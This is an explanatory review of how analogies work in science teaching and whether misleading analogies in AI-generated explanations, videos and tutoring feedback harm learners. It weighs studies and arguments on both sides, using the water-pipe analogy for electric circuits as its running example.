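# Flawed analogies in AI-written science explanations: whether readers notice them, and why they count as a harm

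## How an analogy explains science, and where it can fail

An analogy explains something by comparing it to something the reader already knows. Science teaching relies on analogies. Textbooks compare the atom to a solar system and an electric circuit to plumbing. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems that are trained on text and write answers on request, also often explain science with analogies, and some of these suggest things that are false. A school pupil or medical student may not notice the error, and people disagree about how much harm this does.

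In an analogy, the familiar thing is the source (psychologists often write "base") and the scientific thing is the target. Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, gave what has become the core account of how a reader gets from one to the other. The theory separates attributes, which describe a single object ("the sun is yellow"), from relations, which connect two or more objects ("the planet revolves around the sun"). A reader who hears that the hydrogen atom is like the solar system drops the attributes, such as the sun's color, and keeps the relations. The reader concludes that the electron circles a heavier nucleus that attracts it, as a planet circles the sun. The mapping is the list of what stands for what, here the sun for the nucleus and the planet for the electron.

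Readers carry over only some of the relations in an analogy. The sun is both more massive and hotter than the planets, but readers apply only the difference in mass to the atom. Mass belongs to a system of relations that includes attraction and orbit, since the sun would circle the planet if the planet outweighed it, while heat plays no part in that system. Gentner calls this preference for interlocking relations systematicity.

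Readers then infer things the text doesn't say. *Constraints on Analogical Inference* (Markman, 1997) describes this process as copying with substitution. The reader takes a fact about the source, swaps in the matching parts of the target, and assumes a matching part exists if the target doesn't have one. The paper recounts a 1991 experiment by Clement and Gentner in which people read about space organisms that exhausted the minerals in one spot and so stopped using their underbellies. They also read about a robot that had exhausted the data in one area. When they were asked for one new prediction about the robot, 53% of answers completed the pattern (it would stop using its probes), while 22% carried over a fact from the first story that had no matching cause in the second. People in a control condition picked either of these two facts only 18% of the time.

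Such inferences are the reason to use an analogy, but they can be wrong. Someone who knows that gravity holds the planets in orbit may infer that gravity also holds the electron to the nucleus, but that force is electrical. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, calls the inferences "not guaranteed to be correct" and says that each one must fit the mapping consistently, must not contradict what the reader already knows about the target, and should bear on the reader's goal, if there is one. A breakdown point is a place where something true of the source is false of the target.

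### Water in pipes

Water is the most common analogy for electricity, and *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds* (Gentner and Gentner, 1983) maps the parts of one onto the other.

| Water system | Electric circuit |
|---|---|
| Pump or reservoir | Battery |
| Pipe | Wire |
| Narrow section of pipe | Resistor |
| Pressure difference | Voltage |
| Rate of flow | Current |
| Narrowness | Resistance |

One correct inference from the analogy is that more voltage drives more current through a wire, just as more pressure pushes more water through a pipe each second. By Ohm's law, current equals voltage divided by resistance (I = V/R). The comparison also helps beginners distinguish voltage from current, which they tend to confuse, because pressure and flow are easier to tell apart. One of Gentner and Gentner's interviewees, for example, defined volts as "the strength of the current available to you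 in an outlet".

The analogy between water in a pipe and current in a wire breaks down when either is cut. Water spills from a cut pipe, and keeps spilling if the pump has a supply, but the current in a cut wire stops because charge needs a complete loop and the air in the gap does not normally conduct. This flaw is unlikely to mislead readers, because everybody has seen an empty wall socket and knows that electricity does not leak out of it.

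Width is harder. A wider pipe carries more water and a thicker wire carries more current, so the comparison looks safe, and in direction it is. The amounts differ. For smooth (laminar) flow, Poiseuille's law gives the rate of flow as

Q = πr⁴P / 8ηL

where r is the pipe's radius, L its length, P the pressure difference between its ends and η the viscosity of the fluid. Double the radius and the flow rises by 2⁴, or 16 times. A wire's conductance, the inverse of its resistance, is

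G = πr² / ρL

where ρ is the resistivity of the metal. Double the radius here and the conductance rises 4 times.

The extra r² comes from the pipe wall. Water touching the wall stands still and slows the water beside it. Water in a wide pipe moves faster because most of it is far from the wall. Doubling the radius quadruples both the area and the average speed. Electrons in a metal collide with atoms all through the wire, not just at its surface, so a thicker wire gives them more room but doesn't make them move faster.

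Lecturers demonstrate both laws. In Harvard's *Poiseuille's Law*, one tank drains through a single tube 6 mm across and another through sixteen tubes 3 mm across. Both drain at the same rate, although the sixteen tubes together have four times the cross-sectional area of the single tube. UCSB's *Resistance in different-diameter wires* uses two equal lengths of nichrome wire, 0.643 mm and 0.404 mm thick. Their cross-sectional areas differ by a factor of about 2.5, and so do their resistances. The flow resistances of two equally long pipes with the same ratio of diameters would differ by a factor of about 6.4.

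Readers are supposed to test each inference against what they know of the target, but people mostly ask for explanations of things they don't know. A reader who has never learned the rule for wires knows nothing that contradicts the sixteen-fold figure, and so accepts it. Systematicity makes the mistake even harder to catch. Readers easily discard the wetness of water because it connects to nothing else in the mapping, but the radius law connects pressure, flow and narrowness, the quantities the analogy is about. By Gentner's rules, it is among the first things a reader should carry over to the target. In the 1983 theory, those rules depend only on the structure of what the reader knows, and Gentner calls the plausibility of an inference "a separate matter".

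The analogy misleads a hydraulic engineer, who knows how pipes behave. A reader who wrongly believes that flow through a pipe grows in proportion to its cross-section will correctly predict a four-fold rise for the wire, because that mistake cancels the error in the analogy.

Careful human writers also fail to mention where an analogy stops working. UCF's textbook chapter *Chapter 20 Electric Current, Resistance, and Ohm’s Law* says that a cylinder of greater diameter can carry more current, "again similar to the flow of fluid through a pipe". Its next sentence says that resistance is inversely proportional to cross-sectional area. The passage is accurate, but it doesn't mention that this rule holds only for the wire and not for the pipe. *Water Analogy*, an engineer's column, notes that a pipe's resistance also rises with the flow, while an electrical resistor's stays constant, and its writer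 adds that nobody mentioned this at school. Flow is therefore exactly proportional to pressure, as current is to voltage, only while the water moves smoothly.

A reader can also go wrong with a sound analogy by misunderstanding the familiar thing it draws on. In an interview published as *Current only slows down at the resistor*, a pupil called Amy says that water slows down only in the narrow part of a pipe. Amy then reasons that a resistor slows the current, which is "free to flow through the wire again" afterwards. Amy applies the analogy correctly but is wrong about the water. Once the flow is steady, the same amount of water passes every point each second, and the same is true of charge.

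Gentner and Gentner tested whether people reason from these analogies or only borrow their vocabulary. They compared the water analogy with one in which current is a crowd pushing through gates. The crowd analogy makes it easy to see that two resistors side by side let through more current than one, just as two gates let through more people. People who picture water often think of the resistors as two obstacles and predict less current. Real water would also flow faster through two side-by-side constrictions, so this is the same kind of error as Amy's. The first experiment analysed 15 students who had used the same analogy throughout. Those who pictured water did better on batteries than on resistors, and those who pictured a crowd did the opposite, though the statistical support is borderline.

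The second experiment taught each of 18 people one of three versions, using reservoirs, pumps, or a crowd of mice. In the mice group, 93% of answers said the current through two side-by-side resistors would be at least as high as through one, compared with 63% in the two water groups combined. The reservoir group did not show the predicted advantage in understanding batteries, and it scored only 35% on questions about the flow of water from reservoirs. The samples are tiny, but the resistor result is what one would expect if an analogy shapes answers to questions its author never raised.

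### Flawed and misleading analogies

Every analogy breaks down somewhere, because one that matched its subject in every respect would be a description of the subject itself. HyperPhysics' *What's Wrong with the Water circuit analogy?* says that water in a pipe and current in a wire are such different phenomena that the comparison "must break down at some point". A breakdown point alone therefore doesn't make an analogy bad.

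A flawed analogy does something worse. It asserts a correspondence that does not exist, contradicts itself, or invites a false inference without warning. A misleading analogy is one from which a reader is likely to draw a false belief about the target, whether or not each sentence in it is true. The first definition is about the text, and a physicist could apply it alone in an office. The second needs a reader. The same paragraph on pipes and wires may mislead a fourteen-year-old and do nothing to an electrician. Richland and Zhao (2026), in *Relational Reasoning and Educational Applications*, a review of research on analogy in teaching, warn instructors that learners will not always build the mapping the instructor had in mind. They add that a single, highly concrete analogy carries more risk of misunderstanding than several carefully aligned comparisons. An explanation that offers one vivid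 picture and moves on is the risky kind. (Jones and colleagues' 2025 term "sloppy analogy", for an almost accurate but misleading analogy in AI-generated teaching videos, covers part of this ground.)

Analogies can be flawed in several ways, and the circuit can illustrate them all. One flaw is an invented correspondence, such as the claim that the plastic coating on a cable holds the electricity in, as the wall of a pipe holds in water. The claim is wrong because many overhead power lines are bare metal, and the current does not pour out of them.

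An oversimplification leaves out something the reader will need. "A thicker wire carries more current, as a wider pipe carries more water" is true and is enough for someone choosing between two extension cords, but someone who has to calculate the current also needs to know how much more. An overextension pushes a good mapping past a breakdown point, as in "so a wire twice as thick carries sixteen times the current". Often the reader overextends an analogy that the writer oversimplified, and may later remember the conclusion as something the text stated. That makes it hard to decide whose error it was.

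An analogy can fail because its mapping contradicts itself. An explanation might match voltage to water pressure in one sentence, then match it to flow by describing a high-voltage cable as one with a lot of water rushing through it. Markman shows that when one element of the source stands for two elements of the target, the reader has no principled way to choose which to substitute, and the inferences can be scrambled.

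In principle, an attentive reader who knows no physics could find a self-contradiction by checking each sentence against the mapping, but a beginner who treats voltage and current as one vague "strength" may not see the conflict. An invented correspondence, an oversimplification or an overextension can be internally consistent, and then the reader can catch it only by knowing the target or looking it up.

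### Noticing, learning and feeling sure

Whether a flaw does harm depends on what happens in the reader, and studies measure that in ways that are easy to confuse.

Whether readers notice errors is measured by the detection rate, the share of errors shown to them that they report or reject. This rate needs to be paired with how often the same readers reject correct sentences, because a reader who rejects every sentence detects 100% of the errors.

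Other studies test people after the reading, and the results depend heavily on the questions. Gentner and Gentner admitted people to their second experiment only if they solved at least four of five simple problems with Ohm's law. The groups did about equally well on that test. Differences between the analogies appeared only in questions about combinations of resistors and batteries. Similarly, a pupil who believes the sixteen-fold claim about wire thickness can get full marks on a circuits test that never asks about thickness. Readers can therefore score well despite missing a flaw, and the flaw may never affect anything they have to do.

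A judgment of understanding is a reader's own rating of how well they have understood, or their prediction of their test score. A false inference does not necessarily lower this judgment, because a reader who reasons from wide pipes to thick wires is reasoning the same way as when they went, correctly, from pressure to voltage.

Researchers often assess such judgments by metacomprehension accuracy, which is how closely a reader's judgments across several texts follow their test scores on those texts. This differs from overconfidence. A reader who predicts 70, 80 and 90% on three texts and scores 40, 50 and 60% is overconfident by 30 points on each, but has ranked the texts correctly and knows which one to reread. If another reader predicts 50% on all three and gets the same scores, their average prediction is exactly right, but they can't tell which explanation failed.

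## The case that misleading analogies are a harm

People who count misleading analogies as a harm worry more about plausible comparisons than absurd ones, because a reader who is satisfied with a comparison has no reason to look for another explanation, as a baffled reader might. This worry is part of a wider criticism of language models, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) set out in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* under the name "careless speech".

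### Careless speech

Careless speech is fluent, confident AI output that may be false or incomplete because nobody took enough care over it. Developers train a language model to predict likely text, then adjust it to give answers that people like. Truth is one of their aims, alongside helpfulness and profit. Wachter and colleagues therefore call these models "incidental truth tellers". Their answers are often right because true statements are common in the training text, but no developer has a complete set of established facts to check the answers against.

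This is close to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, the speech of someone who doesn't care whether it is true. Wachter and colleagues accept only part of the comparison, because developers do push their models toward true answers. A careless speaker takes too few precautions. A program can't care about anything, so Wachter and colleagues blame the companies that provide it.

A response counts as careless speech only if an average user would reasonably take it as factual and it has at least one of seven faults. It may contain errors or inventions, rely on a single school of thought, leave out context that the reader needs, or give no sign of uncertainty. It may also cite no sources, cite sources that have no real connection to the text, or summarize a source wrongly.

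This list doesn't include analogies, but a misleading one fits most naturally under missing context, since the reader never learns where the comparison stops. Readers can be misled even if they know an analogy isn't meant literally. Someone who hears that enzymes are like a conductor knows that enzymes don't hold batons, but still has to work out which other facts about conductors to ignore, and a confident explanation doesn't help with that.

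Wachter and colleagues worry less about obvious hallucinations, such as an invented political scandal, than about inaccuracies so slight that only an expert would detect them. The people who need the explanation are not experts, and tone doesn't help them spot the errors, because models tend to sound equally sure of everything. The paper's examples come from models of 2023 and early 2024, which made cruder mistakes than current models do. Errors do less damage overall as they become rarer, but readers also have less reason to look for them.

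A single answer may leave a reader with a false belief, which Wachter and colleagues call "the harm of being misinformed", but that belief may never harm the reader further. They expect the greater damage to build up slowly, as people repeat the errors, publish them and train new models on the result.

Wachter and colleagues give the example of an American teenager who didn't speak Scots but wrote most of the Scots-language Wikipedia, looking up words in a dictionary and keeping the English sentence structure. Few people visited the pages, so the mistakes survived. Developers train language models on Wikipedia, and when Wachter and colleagues asked ChatGPT for an answer in Scots in January 2024, they got something like English in a comic accent. They did not trace that answer to those pages, so the case illustrates how errors could pass from training data into a model's answers but doesn't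 prove that they did. They also point out that image generators get worse when repeatedly trained on a mix of real pictures and their own output, and they think the same is likely for text.

Misleading analogies could accumulate in this way too. If thousands of pupils ask a handful of models about enzymes and get the same comparison, they may end up with the same misconception, and then classmates can't correct each other. This is a forecast, and Wachter and colleagues themselves say that a full account of the collective damage is not yet possible.

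### Sloppy analogies in teaching videos

Jones, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated “Slop” in Online Biomedical Science Educational Videos*, looked for careless speech on YouTube and TikTok, where students go for help. In February and March 2025 they searched both sites for ten topics in biochemistry and cell biology that first-year medical students often find hard, such as the urea cycle. After removing duplicates, off-topic results and videos not in English, they had 1,082 videos. One researcher watched at least 30 seconds of each, or all of the shorter ones, and flagged any with signs of AI. Three reviewers then watched the flagged videos in full. The team judged 57 of the 1,082 (5.3%) to be AI-generated "slop".

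Jones and colleagues define slop as material that comes mostly or entirely from generative AI, with little or no apparent human care for whether it is accurate, fluent or helpful. By care they mean both effort, such as checking and editing, and having something at stake if the result is bad. Because the definition depends on how the material was made, even accurate material can be slop.

Two of the researchers then watched the 57 videos, plus six AI-generated ones from a separate search, and sorted their problems into 16 codes. The codes cover both presentation, such as robotic narration, garbled text and distracting music, and content, such as factual errors, missing context and "sloppy analogies". A video counted as slop if it had at least two of the 16 problems and at least one feature of careless speech. Every video that the reviewers had already judged likely to be AI-generated met this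 standard, which suggests the standard was not demanding.

Jones and colleagues use an account in which a good analogy matches things with similar meanings and similar relations to the things around them. They list three common kinds of flawed analogy. A meaningless analogy lacks a real correspondence. A misleading or misemphasized one draws the learner's attention to a similarity that doesn't matter. An overextended one carries a comparison too far, like the sixteen-fold claim about wires.

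One video compares the nicotinic acetylcholine receptor, a channel in the membranes of nerve and muscle cells, to a gate into a beehive. Molecules of acetylcholine, a chemical signal, are the worker bees that open the gate, and a sodium ion is the queen bee they let in. Jones and colleagues call the analogy "baffling, not illuminating". They accept that the channel is like a gate but find no other match. Hives have no gates, a queen seldom leaves the hive, and worker bees, unlike acetylcholine, come and go freely and do many jobs.

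Most of these mistakes, however, are about bees. The script misstates facts about hives to make them fit the receptor, so a student who knows nothing about beekeeping may still correctly learn that acetylcholine opens a channel and sodium enters the cell. A student could draw a false inference, since a hive has one queen whereas thousands of sodium ions can pass each time the channel opens, but a student who knows about bees has good reason to distrust the whole comparison.

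Another video says that enzymes coordinate the body's reactions "just as a conductor ensures each instrument plays in harmony". This is a much better analogy, because some enzymes do regulate the pace of other reactions. But Jones and colleagues object that it makes enzymes seem to "choose" which pathways to speed up or slow down, and puts control of metabolism in one place. Control is actually spread mostly over many enzymes, each responding to conditions around it. For instance, one enzyme early in the breakdown of sugar slows down when ATP, the cell's main energy carrier, is plentiful, because ATP binds to it.

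Jones and colleagues describe the frequency of "almost-accurate, yet misleading analogies" as one of the most insidious features of AI-generated videos, and the phrase fits the conductor analogy far better than the bee analogy. A conductor hears the whole orchestra, decides what it needs and signals to the players. These facts form a connected system, the kind that readers carry over to the new subject, according to Gentner's theory. The video also describes orchestras correctly, so a student can't use knowledge of music to spot the error, which is about enzymes, the subject the student came to learn.

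The article gives no count of the videos with sloppy analogies, leaving the codes for individual videos to a spreadsheet appendix. The conductor video appears to be one of the six from the separate search, so it is not part of the 5.3%. Dietderich (2026), in *OUWB researchers urge caution following their study of AI-generated content*, an article from the researchers' medical school, quotes Newman as saying that "analogy after analogy that never actually made sense" was among the most common things the team saw. (The same article says that the team analyzed more than 1,000 AI-generated videos. In fact that was the number they screened, whoever had made them.)

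A count would also depend on who judges the analogies. Several videos compared the electron transport chain, a series of proteins that pass electrons along inside a cell's mitochondria, to a relay race. Jones and colleagues list this comparison as sloppy without saying why. It leaves out a lot, including what the chain is for, but a teacher could reasonably defend it as a starting point because electrons pass from one carrier to the next.

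Human teachers make bad analogies too, and Jones and colleagues say that AI adds no new hazard. They object that it removes the effort of thinking up an analogy. Someone who makes that effort will probably notice if the analogy makes no sense, but this check disappears when a model supplies one in seconds. Classroom teachers can also correct misunderstandings on the spot and may face consequences for explaining things badly, unlike anonymous uploaders. Jones and colleagues advise beginners studying alone not to ask a language model for analogies, because a beginner can't tell whether the answer is any good.

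The study gives this advice only partial support. The researchers had experts judge the videos and did not test learners who watched them. They coded only AI-generated videos, so their results don't show whether human-made ones have fewer sloppy analogies. They also did not consider possible benefits. They mention three small trials in which students learned about as much from AI-made videos as from conventional material, but experts had edited and fact-checked the AI-made videos, so the trials provide little evidence about slop.

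The screening also missed AI videos without obvious signs. Jones told Dietderich that the team was in effect looking for the "worst of the worst", and that the number would be much higher a year later. The true share of AI-generated videos in early 2025 was therefore probably above 5.3%, but the missed videos may have been better made, with better analogies. The YouTube slop attracted roughly a tenth of the average engagement, though the figures varied so widely that this difference was not statistically significant. Ten of the 47 YouTube slop videos had no likes.

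### Errors that students can and cannot see

A mock exam at the University of Munich shows more clearly why a slightly wrong explanation might be worse than a ridiculous one. *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) examined the feedback that GPT-4 wrote for 70 students in an introductory statistics course. The model had the instructors' correct solutions and instructions to use "relevant examples or analogies", though the researchers did not count analogies separately. They found at least one error in 167 of the 2,389 pieces of feedback, or 7%.

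Herklotz and colleagues separate errors that students can easily identify from those that "silently" introduce a wrong concept. In ten cases, for example, students correctly gave an amount as 0.3021 euros, but the feedback marked them wrong because the model solution was 30 cents. Feedback on a question about dogs and cats mentioned birds and fish. Such mistakes are annoying and could unsettle a student who was already unsure, but most people would notice them.

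The silent errors look like ordinary teaching. Eight pieces of feedback confused ordinal variables, whose categories have an order (such as "low, medium, high"), with nominal ones, whose categories don't (such as eye color). Six others did not mention that Spearman's coefficient, a measure of correlation, is suitable for ordinal data. A first-term student has no obvious way to spot either problem. The conductor analogy is like these errors, while the beehive analogy is more like the birds and fish.

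The researchers based this distinction on their own sense of what students would notice, since they did not ask students to find the errors. They also don't say how many of the 167 were silent. But students who answered wrongly, and so most needed a correct explanation, were more likely to get a faulty one. About 11% of the feedback on wrong answers contained an error, compared with under 3% of the feedback on right answers.

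Some experimental evidence supports treating noticed errors as less serious. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, a study of math tutoring, learners still made progress when all their feedback was wrong, apparently because they detected the errors and spent longer on the feedback. Learners who already knew more were better at recognizing that the feedback was wrong. But in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025), learners caught only about 15% of the errors the researchers planted in a chatbot's answers.

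### What the harm consists of

"Harm" can mean several things here, and evidence for one of them may do nothing for the others.

The simplest harm is a false belief. For Wachter and colleagues, a reader who forms one has already been harmed, even if the belief has no further consequences. To show that an analogy causes false beliefs, researchers have to ask readers about the point where it fails, such as whether one enzyme directs the others, and compare their answers with those of people who read the same explanation without the analogy. They also need to ask beforehand, since some students may already think of enzymes as managers before they read an orchestra analogy. Gentner and Gentner's small experiment with water and crowd analogies comes close to this design, but the analogies came from researchers, not an AI. An expert who calls an analogy misleading is predicting how such a test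 would turn out.

Unearned confidence is a separate harm because it doesn't require a false belief. A student could learn almost nothing from the conductor video and still feel that they understand metabolism. Jones and colleagues think this "illusion of understanding" is what makes sloppy analogies particularly damaging, and that video makes it worse because viewers can watch without making any effort. They suspect that clumsy production currently protects some viewers, who find a robotic voice less trustworthy, and that this protection will fade as AI video improves.

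To test whether an analogy gives readers unearned confidence, researchers need to compare readers' test scores and their ratings of their own understanding, with and without the analogy. If both rise together, the analogy has helped. If only the ratings rise, the confidence is unearned, and researchers then need to find out whether those readers stop studying sooner or check less. Satisfaction surveys can't show whether confidence is unearned. In Munich, 93% of the students who answered the survey question rated the feedback as rather or very useful, but most of the feedback was correct, so their ratings may well have been justified.

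A false belief can also cause errors later. A medical student who pictures metabolism as having a single conductor may expect a drug that blocks one enzyme to disrupt all of metabolism, or may not think to ask how other enzymes will respond. This could be the most serious kind of harm, since medical students' mistakes may eventually affect patients, but it is also the hardest to demonstrate. Researchers would have to follow the same people for months or years, check that later teaching had not corrected the belief, and show that it led to wrong answers or decisions.

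Showing the collective damage that Wachter and colleagues predict would take even more evidence. Someone would have to trace an error from a model's output into other people's writing, and then into new models or the beliefs of people who never used the first one. Newman told Dietderich that perpetuating bad knowledge is a bigger danger than the first viewing, but the video study did not measure it.

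Finally, a reader may have a complaint even if nothing bad follows. A pharmacist who fills a prescription without reading it has failed the customer even if the drug happens to be the right one. Wachter and colleagues call careless speech "epistemologically irresponsible" for a similar reason, and under the definition that Jones and colleagues use, an entirely accurate video can be slop. The complaint depends on what the company or uploader did to check the explanation, what they told readers about its reliability, and whether readers had good reason to trust it, none of which test scores measure. A clear warning would weaken the complaint, but Wachter and colleagues argue that companies advertise their models as knowledgeable and put the warnings where users easily miss them.

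Many philosophers would call this a wrong rather than a harm, because the reader ends up no worse off. The complaint is also more about carelessness than about analogies. A teacher who works hard on the conductor comparison and still misses the problem with it may mislead a whole class without wronging anyone in this sense.

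## The case that imperfect analogies are worth their flaws

A teacher who knows what is wrong with the conductor analogy might still use it. Students who have just learned that a cell runs thousands of reactions need some idea of why the reactions don't all run at full speed, and "something like a conductor regulates them" is a start. The teacher can explain later that no single enzyme controls them all. On this view, an analogy should be judged by how much it improves students' understanding, which it can do even if part of it is false.

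### Lies-to-children

In their popular science book *The Science of Discworld*, Terry Pratchett, Ian Stewart and Jack Cohen use the term "lie-to-children" only for a false statement that leads a child's mind toward a more accurate explanation. The child could not appreciate that explanation without being "primed with the lie" (quoted in Kastens and Chayes, 2011, *Telling Lies to Children*).

A common example is the Bohr model of the atom, in which electrons circle the nucleus like planets. Electrons don't do this, but teachers still use the model with beginners. Gaszczyk and Krogulska (2024), in *Lying by explaining*, defend the practice. They imagine a physics teacher who chooses the Bohr model for primary school pupils at a summer camp because a more exact model would confuse them. The pupils come away with a false belief about orbits, but also with some grasp of an atom's parts and how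 they relate. Some philosophers deny that a false explanation can give anyone understanding. Others, such as Catherine Elgin, who calls these explanations "felicitous falsehoods", think that understanding comes in degrees. Gaszczyk and Krogulska also cite classroom research by McKagan and colleagues, which suggests that starting with a simple, false theory may help students understand a more exact one later. The defense depends on evidence of this kind, because teaching the Bohr model would be a mistake if it made later physics harder to learn.

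Kastens and Chayes, a geoscientist and her 15-year-old daughter, tried to work out which simplifications do the least harm. They would rather leave something out than say something untrue. For example, they consider it relatively harmless to tell young children that the moon causes the tides without mentioning the sun. They object to anything a later teacher will have to unteach, such as the rule from Chayes's second-grade class that you can't subtract a large number from a smaller one. They also think teachers should know the fuller story and preferably have a plan for helping pupils reach it.

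They also object to simplifications that lead to a contradiction the teacher can't explain, and their example of this is an analogy. Chayes learned that raindrops make a rainbow by acting like prisms. But two prisms make two rainbows, so countless raindrops should make countless rainbows, and we see only one. (Each drop does spread out the colors, but an observer sees only one color from any given drop.) Chayes applied a fact about prisms to raindrops, as readers do according to Gentner's theory, and noticed the problem because everyone knows what a rainbow looks like.

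By these criteria, "a thicker wire carries more current, as a wider pipe carries more water" is a good simplification. It is true, and the next teacher only has to add how much more current the thicker wire carries. The orchestra conductor analogy is worse because it suggests central control, which the next teacher will have to correct.

In the discussion below the essay, Kastens quotes a 2013 article by the education researchers Duncan and Rivet, who argue that school curricula should include inaccurate "stepping-stone ideas". But they mean ideas that research has shown to help pupils reach the accurate version, and few analogies have such evidence.

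Relying on later correction is risky because it may never come. Pupils like John's will probably study atoms again because the school curriculum includes them. But someone who asks a language model about enzymes out of curiosity has no next lesson, and the model usually has no information about what that person will study later. No one checks the answer before that person reads it, either. The Hechinger Report, in an article about errors in AI teaching, points out that teachers can vet AI output before giving it to students, but students who learn directly from the AI lack this protection.

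On the other hand, people who never return to a subject may never need the exact version. An adult who always thinks of enzymes as conductors will probably be fine. An uncorrected belief matters more for someone who acts on it, such as a patient who reads about a drug and decides whether to keep taking it. Medical students will almost certainly study metabolism again, so what matters for them is whether the later teaching replaces the analogy.

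### What readers gain from an analogy

An analogy that leaves readers with a false belief is worth using only if it teaches something that a plain explanation doesn't. Donnelly and McDaniel (1993), in *Use of Analogy in Learning Scientific Concepts*, ran four experiments comparing analogies with literal explanations of the same scientific concepts. The first used text alone, the second added a video to the text, the third included a video only with the literal version, and in the fourth, people read only about the familiar domain. Multiple-choice questions tested both details and inferences. People consistently did better on details after a literal explanation and better on inferences after an analogy. Donnelly and McDaniel also examined individual differences in the second experiment, and found that the pattern was strong among people new to science, who are the most likely to need an explanation.

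Bernardo's replication, in *The Use of Analogies in Learning Scientific Concepts in Psychology*, gives examples of both kinds of question and shows how big the effect can be. Half of the 94 participants, all psychology students at the University of the Philippines, read literal passages about ten concepts, and the other half read the same passages with analogies added. One passage described Daniel Kahneman's theory that mental activities draw on a limited supply of mental resources. The analogy compared the activities to areas of a city that need electricity, and the brain to NAPOCOR, the power company that distributes it. A detail question asked what the brain uses to decide which tasks get resources, and the passage had stated the answer (a "resource allocation policy"). An inference question asked what would probably happen if there weren't enough resources for several tasks, and readers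 had to work out the answer.

| | Literal passages | Passages with analogies |
|---|---|---|
| Detail questions correct | 78.19% | 73.30% |
| Inference questions correct | 50.00% | 55.21% |

There were 20 questions of each kind, so the students who read analogies got about one more inference question right and one more detail question wrong than the other group, and the total scores were almost identical. Supporters of analogies can reasonably say that inference matters more, since a student can look up a detail, but one question in 20 is a small gain.

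Readers may not have to give up details to benefit from an analogy. McDaniel and Donnelly found in *Learning with Analogy and Elaborative Interrogation* that highlighting key words in a text with an analogy raised factual learning to about the level of a literal text. Diagrams made no difference. Donnelly's earlier dissertation, *Does analogy enhance comprehension of scientific concepts?* (1990), found that the gap between details and inferences disappeared when people had to map the familiar thing onto the unfamiliar one themselves. People did worse when they had to invent the familiar half of the analogy.

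Gray and Holyoak (2021), in *Teaching by Analogy*, explain how a partly wrong analogy can still help. Their example compares a cell to a restaurant kitchen. Ribosomes, which build proteins, correspond to cooks, and the proteins to dishes. As in Gentner's theory, students carry over who makes what and ignore what cooks look like. This gives them a pattern of cause and effect for the cell, which is too small to watch. Gray and Holyoak point out that kitchens don't reproduce by splitting in two, and that the analogy doesn't capture how a cell regulates which genes are active. They still value it as a deliberate simplification that emphasizes the most important relations.

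An older experiment they describe shows that a far-fetched comparison can help people solve a problem. Gick and Holyoak asked students how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumor with rays when any ray strong enough to kill the tumor would also kill the healthy tissue in its path. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumor from different directions, and about 10% of students found it unaided. Other students first read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers down many roads at once. About 40% of them solved the problem without being told that the story was relevant, and another 30% did so after a hint. An army differs from a ray in nearly every respect, but those differences didn't affect the solution.

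Gray and Holyoak's defense is conditional, however. They say the kitchen analogy can still be valuable if the instructor recognizes its shortcomings, and they advise instructors to explain what corresponds to what and where the comparison stops. They cite a 1990 study by Bean and colleagues in which high school students learned about the cell by comparing it to a factory. Students who got a picture, a study guide and an explicit explanation of how the two correspond did better than those who got only the study guide. Gray and Holyoak also note some research suggesting that analogies may even harm less able students.

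The benefits in these experiments come mostly from the parts of the analogy that hold. Someone who knows about power cuts can answer Bernardo's inference question by imagining a city that is short of electricity. But a city can also buy power from its neighbors, whereas in Kahneman's theory the brain has a fixed supply. A reader could gain from the first comparison and be misled by the second. *The Influence of Analogy in Children's Acquisition of New Information from Text* examined mistaken inferences among elementary school children. In every grade, children who read passages with analogies did better than those who read passages without them. Both groups made certain mistakes, such as attributing feelings to inanimate things.

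The kitchen analogy might mislead in the same way as the conductor analogy. Many kitchens have a head chef who decides what everyone cooks, so a student could easily conclude that some part of the cell makes such decisions. This risk is one reason for the condition about instructors, but someone reading alone has no instructor.

### What readers would otherwise have read

A fair comparison sets a model's analogy against what readers might have done instead of asking the model, such as opening a textbook, watching a video or giving up. Critics tend to compare the analogy with an accurate explanation from an expert, but most readers don't have an expert available.

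Textbooks set a low standard for explaining analogies. *Do Analogies in Geoscience Textbooks Inflate Judgments of Understanding?* (Griffin, Hildenbrand and Wiley, 2025) reports a count by Poe and colleagues, who found 874 analogies in seven widely used introductory geoscience textbooks and online materials. In 81% of cases, the text didn't explain how the familiar thing corresponded to the geology. *Getting the Most out of Analogies in the Geoscience Classroom* (LaDue and Rhoades, 2026) quotes a textbook passage that says the low-density crust of a continent "acts like a life preserver keeping the continent afloat". The reader has to work out that density is what matters and that the crust doesn't exist for the purpose of keeping the continent afloat.

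An analogy can be accurate without a mapping. Griffin and colleagues quote a textbook sentence saying that magma is less dense than solid rock and so rises "like oil rises above vinegar in salad dressing", which is clear enough as it is. The count therefore shows how often textbooks leave the mapping to readers, not how often their analogies are wrong. Still, a language model that gives a vivid comparison without a mapping is doing what textbook authors usually do. Readers can also ask the model what corresponds to what, which they can't do with a textbook, though they have to think of asking.

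Human tutors are a more demanding comparison. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a randomized trial in UK classrooms in which LearnLM, a Google model, tutored pupils in mathematics under the supervision of human tutors. The model helped pupils correct their misconceptions as well as human tutors did when working without it. The trial assigned the source of help separately for each session, so it measured immediate results and could not isolate the effect of months of use. It is also weak evidence about pupils who use a model without supervision, or about analogies in particular.

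The comparison with textbooks shows that the problem is old, but there is evidence that these brief analogies do some harm. In their second experiment, Griffin and colleagues gave 54 undergraduates six passages of 900 to 1,100 words from a geology textbook. Half read versions with the textbook's analogies, which did not explain how the analogies mapped onto the geology, and half read the same passages without the analogies. On tests that required inference, the analogies gave no overall benefit. For two of the six topics, weathering and uplift, students who read the analogies did worse, though both differences were only borderline statistically significant. A 2026 conference paper, *Understanding the Effects of Simple Analogies on Comprehension and Metacomprehension in Geoscience*, reports more firmly that simple analogies in authentic texts harmed undergraduates' comprehension.

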